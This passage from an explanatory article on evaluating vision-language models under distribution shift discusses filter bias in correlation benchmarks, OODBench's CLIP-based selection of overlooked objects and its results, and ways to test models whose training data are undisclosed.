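The 30-point filter also adds some bias. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time whether or not the feature is present. Tested on ten pictures with the feature and ten without, it would show a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 13% of the time. With three such models making independent errors, about a third of the questions would pass by chance. Since 64% passed, many of the effects are probably real, but not necessarily all.

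Training on such examples can help with new ones. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images for some of the correlations, and its accuracy on the original images for the held-out correlations rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. However, there were only about 25 held-out correlations, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points.

### OODBench: objects that two models overlook

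*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for difficult cases. Its photos of everyday scenes and streets came from four datasets whose annotators had listed the objects in each photo. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, then scored how well each object's name matched the photo.

Lin and colleagues justify this step by deriving what the ideal score would be. In a training batch, an image's own caption $c$ comes from $p(c \mid x)$ and the other captions come from $p(c)$. The score that best picks out the right caption is then

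$$s(x,c) = \tau \log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)} + b(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $b(x)$ is the same for all captions of an image. Dividing by $p(c)$ is the same correction for class frequency that logit adjustment makes. A low score therefore means that the photo provides little evidence for the caption.

An object counts as out-of-distribution for a scoring model if its score is below a threshold or if another class scores higher. Objects that are out-of-distribution for one of the two models form the easier set, and those that are out-of-distribution for both form the hard set. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this image contain a bicycle?", and half of the correct answers are "no".

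The paper appeared in February 2026, but its newest identifiable model, Qwen2.5-VL, dates from early 2025. GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the in-distribution questions correctly, 73.4% on the easier set and 65.1% on the hard set. Of the ten models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best on the hard set, at 68.7%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy from 63.5% to 73.5% but didn't help GPT-4o.

These drops are weak evidence about distribution shift. Only one class in a photo can have the highest score, so in a photo of a person at a table with a fork, at least two of the three objects meet the second condition. The hard set will therefore contain many small or partly hidden objects in ordinary scenes. Such objects are harder to see in any photo, including a model's training photos. The filter also concentrates annotation mistakes, as in ImageNet-A.

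Lin and colleagues checked whether the result depends on their two scoring models. On the COCO photos, replacing one or both with other image-text models changed the accuracy of four tested models by at most about 2 points. But all the scoring models learned to match images with text, so they may overlook the same objects.

The results in these benchmark papers are all for models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do considerably better.

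### What to test when the training data are undisclosed

Without the training data, nobody can establish that a test image is new in kind. Three other approaches still give useful answers.

**Newly taken photos** can't have been in the training set if the photographer takes them after the model's release and keeps them offline. The model can't have memorised these photos, but it may have trained on similar types of image. As with ImageNetV2, the new photos may also be harder than the old ones, so comparing accuracy on the two sets requires a reference network whose training images are known and include neither set.

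Suppose a web-trained model scores 90% on the old set and 80% on the new photos, while the reference network scores 75% and 68%. Subtracting the reference network's 7-point drop from the web-trained model's 10-point drop leaves 3 points to explain. A drop the same size as the reference network's on the probit scale would take the web-trained model from 90% to 85.9%, which leaves 5.9 points to explain. When the two models differ this much in accuracy, a careful report includes both figures.

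Controlled retraining, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues and Kempf and colleagues used, is the best way to find out what a type of training image contributes. It takes a lot of compute, since each of the larger CLIP models took days to train on four or eight data-centre GPUs. It also tests a training recipe at a smaller scale, so applying the result to a commercial model requires assuming that the model's data and training work in a similar way.

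A tester can measure **subgroup differences** without knowing what was in the training data. The tester fixes the groups before running any model, then compares accuracy between them. When the groups are two contexts, the comparison is most precise if the tester photographs the same objects in both. Suppose that, of 400 objects, the model recognises 60 only in the usual context and 20 only in the unusual one. Accuracy is then 10 points lower in the unusual context, with a 95% margin of about 4.4 points by the formula given earlier for two networks tested on the same images. The tester still doesn't know whether the unusual context was rare in training, but someone deciding whether to use the model in that context can act on the 10-point difference either way.
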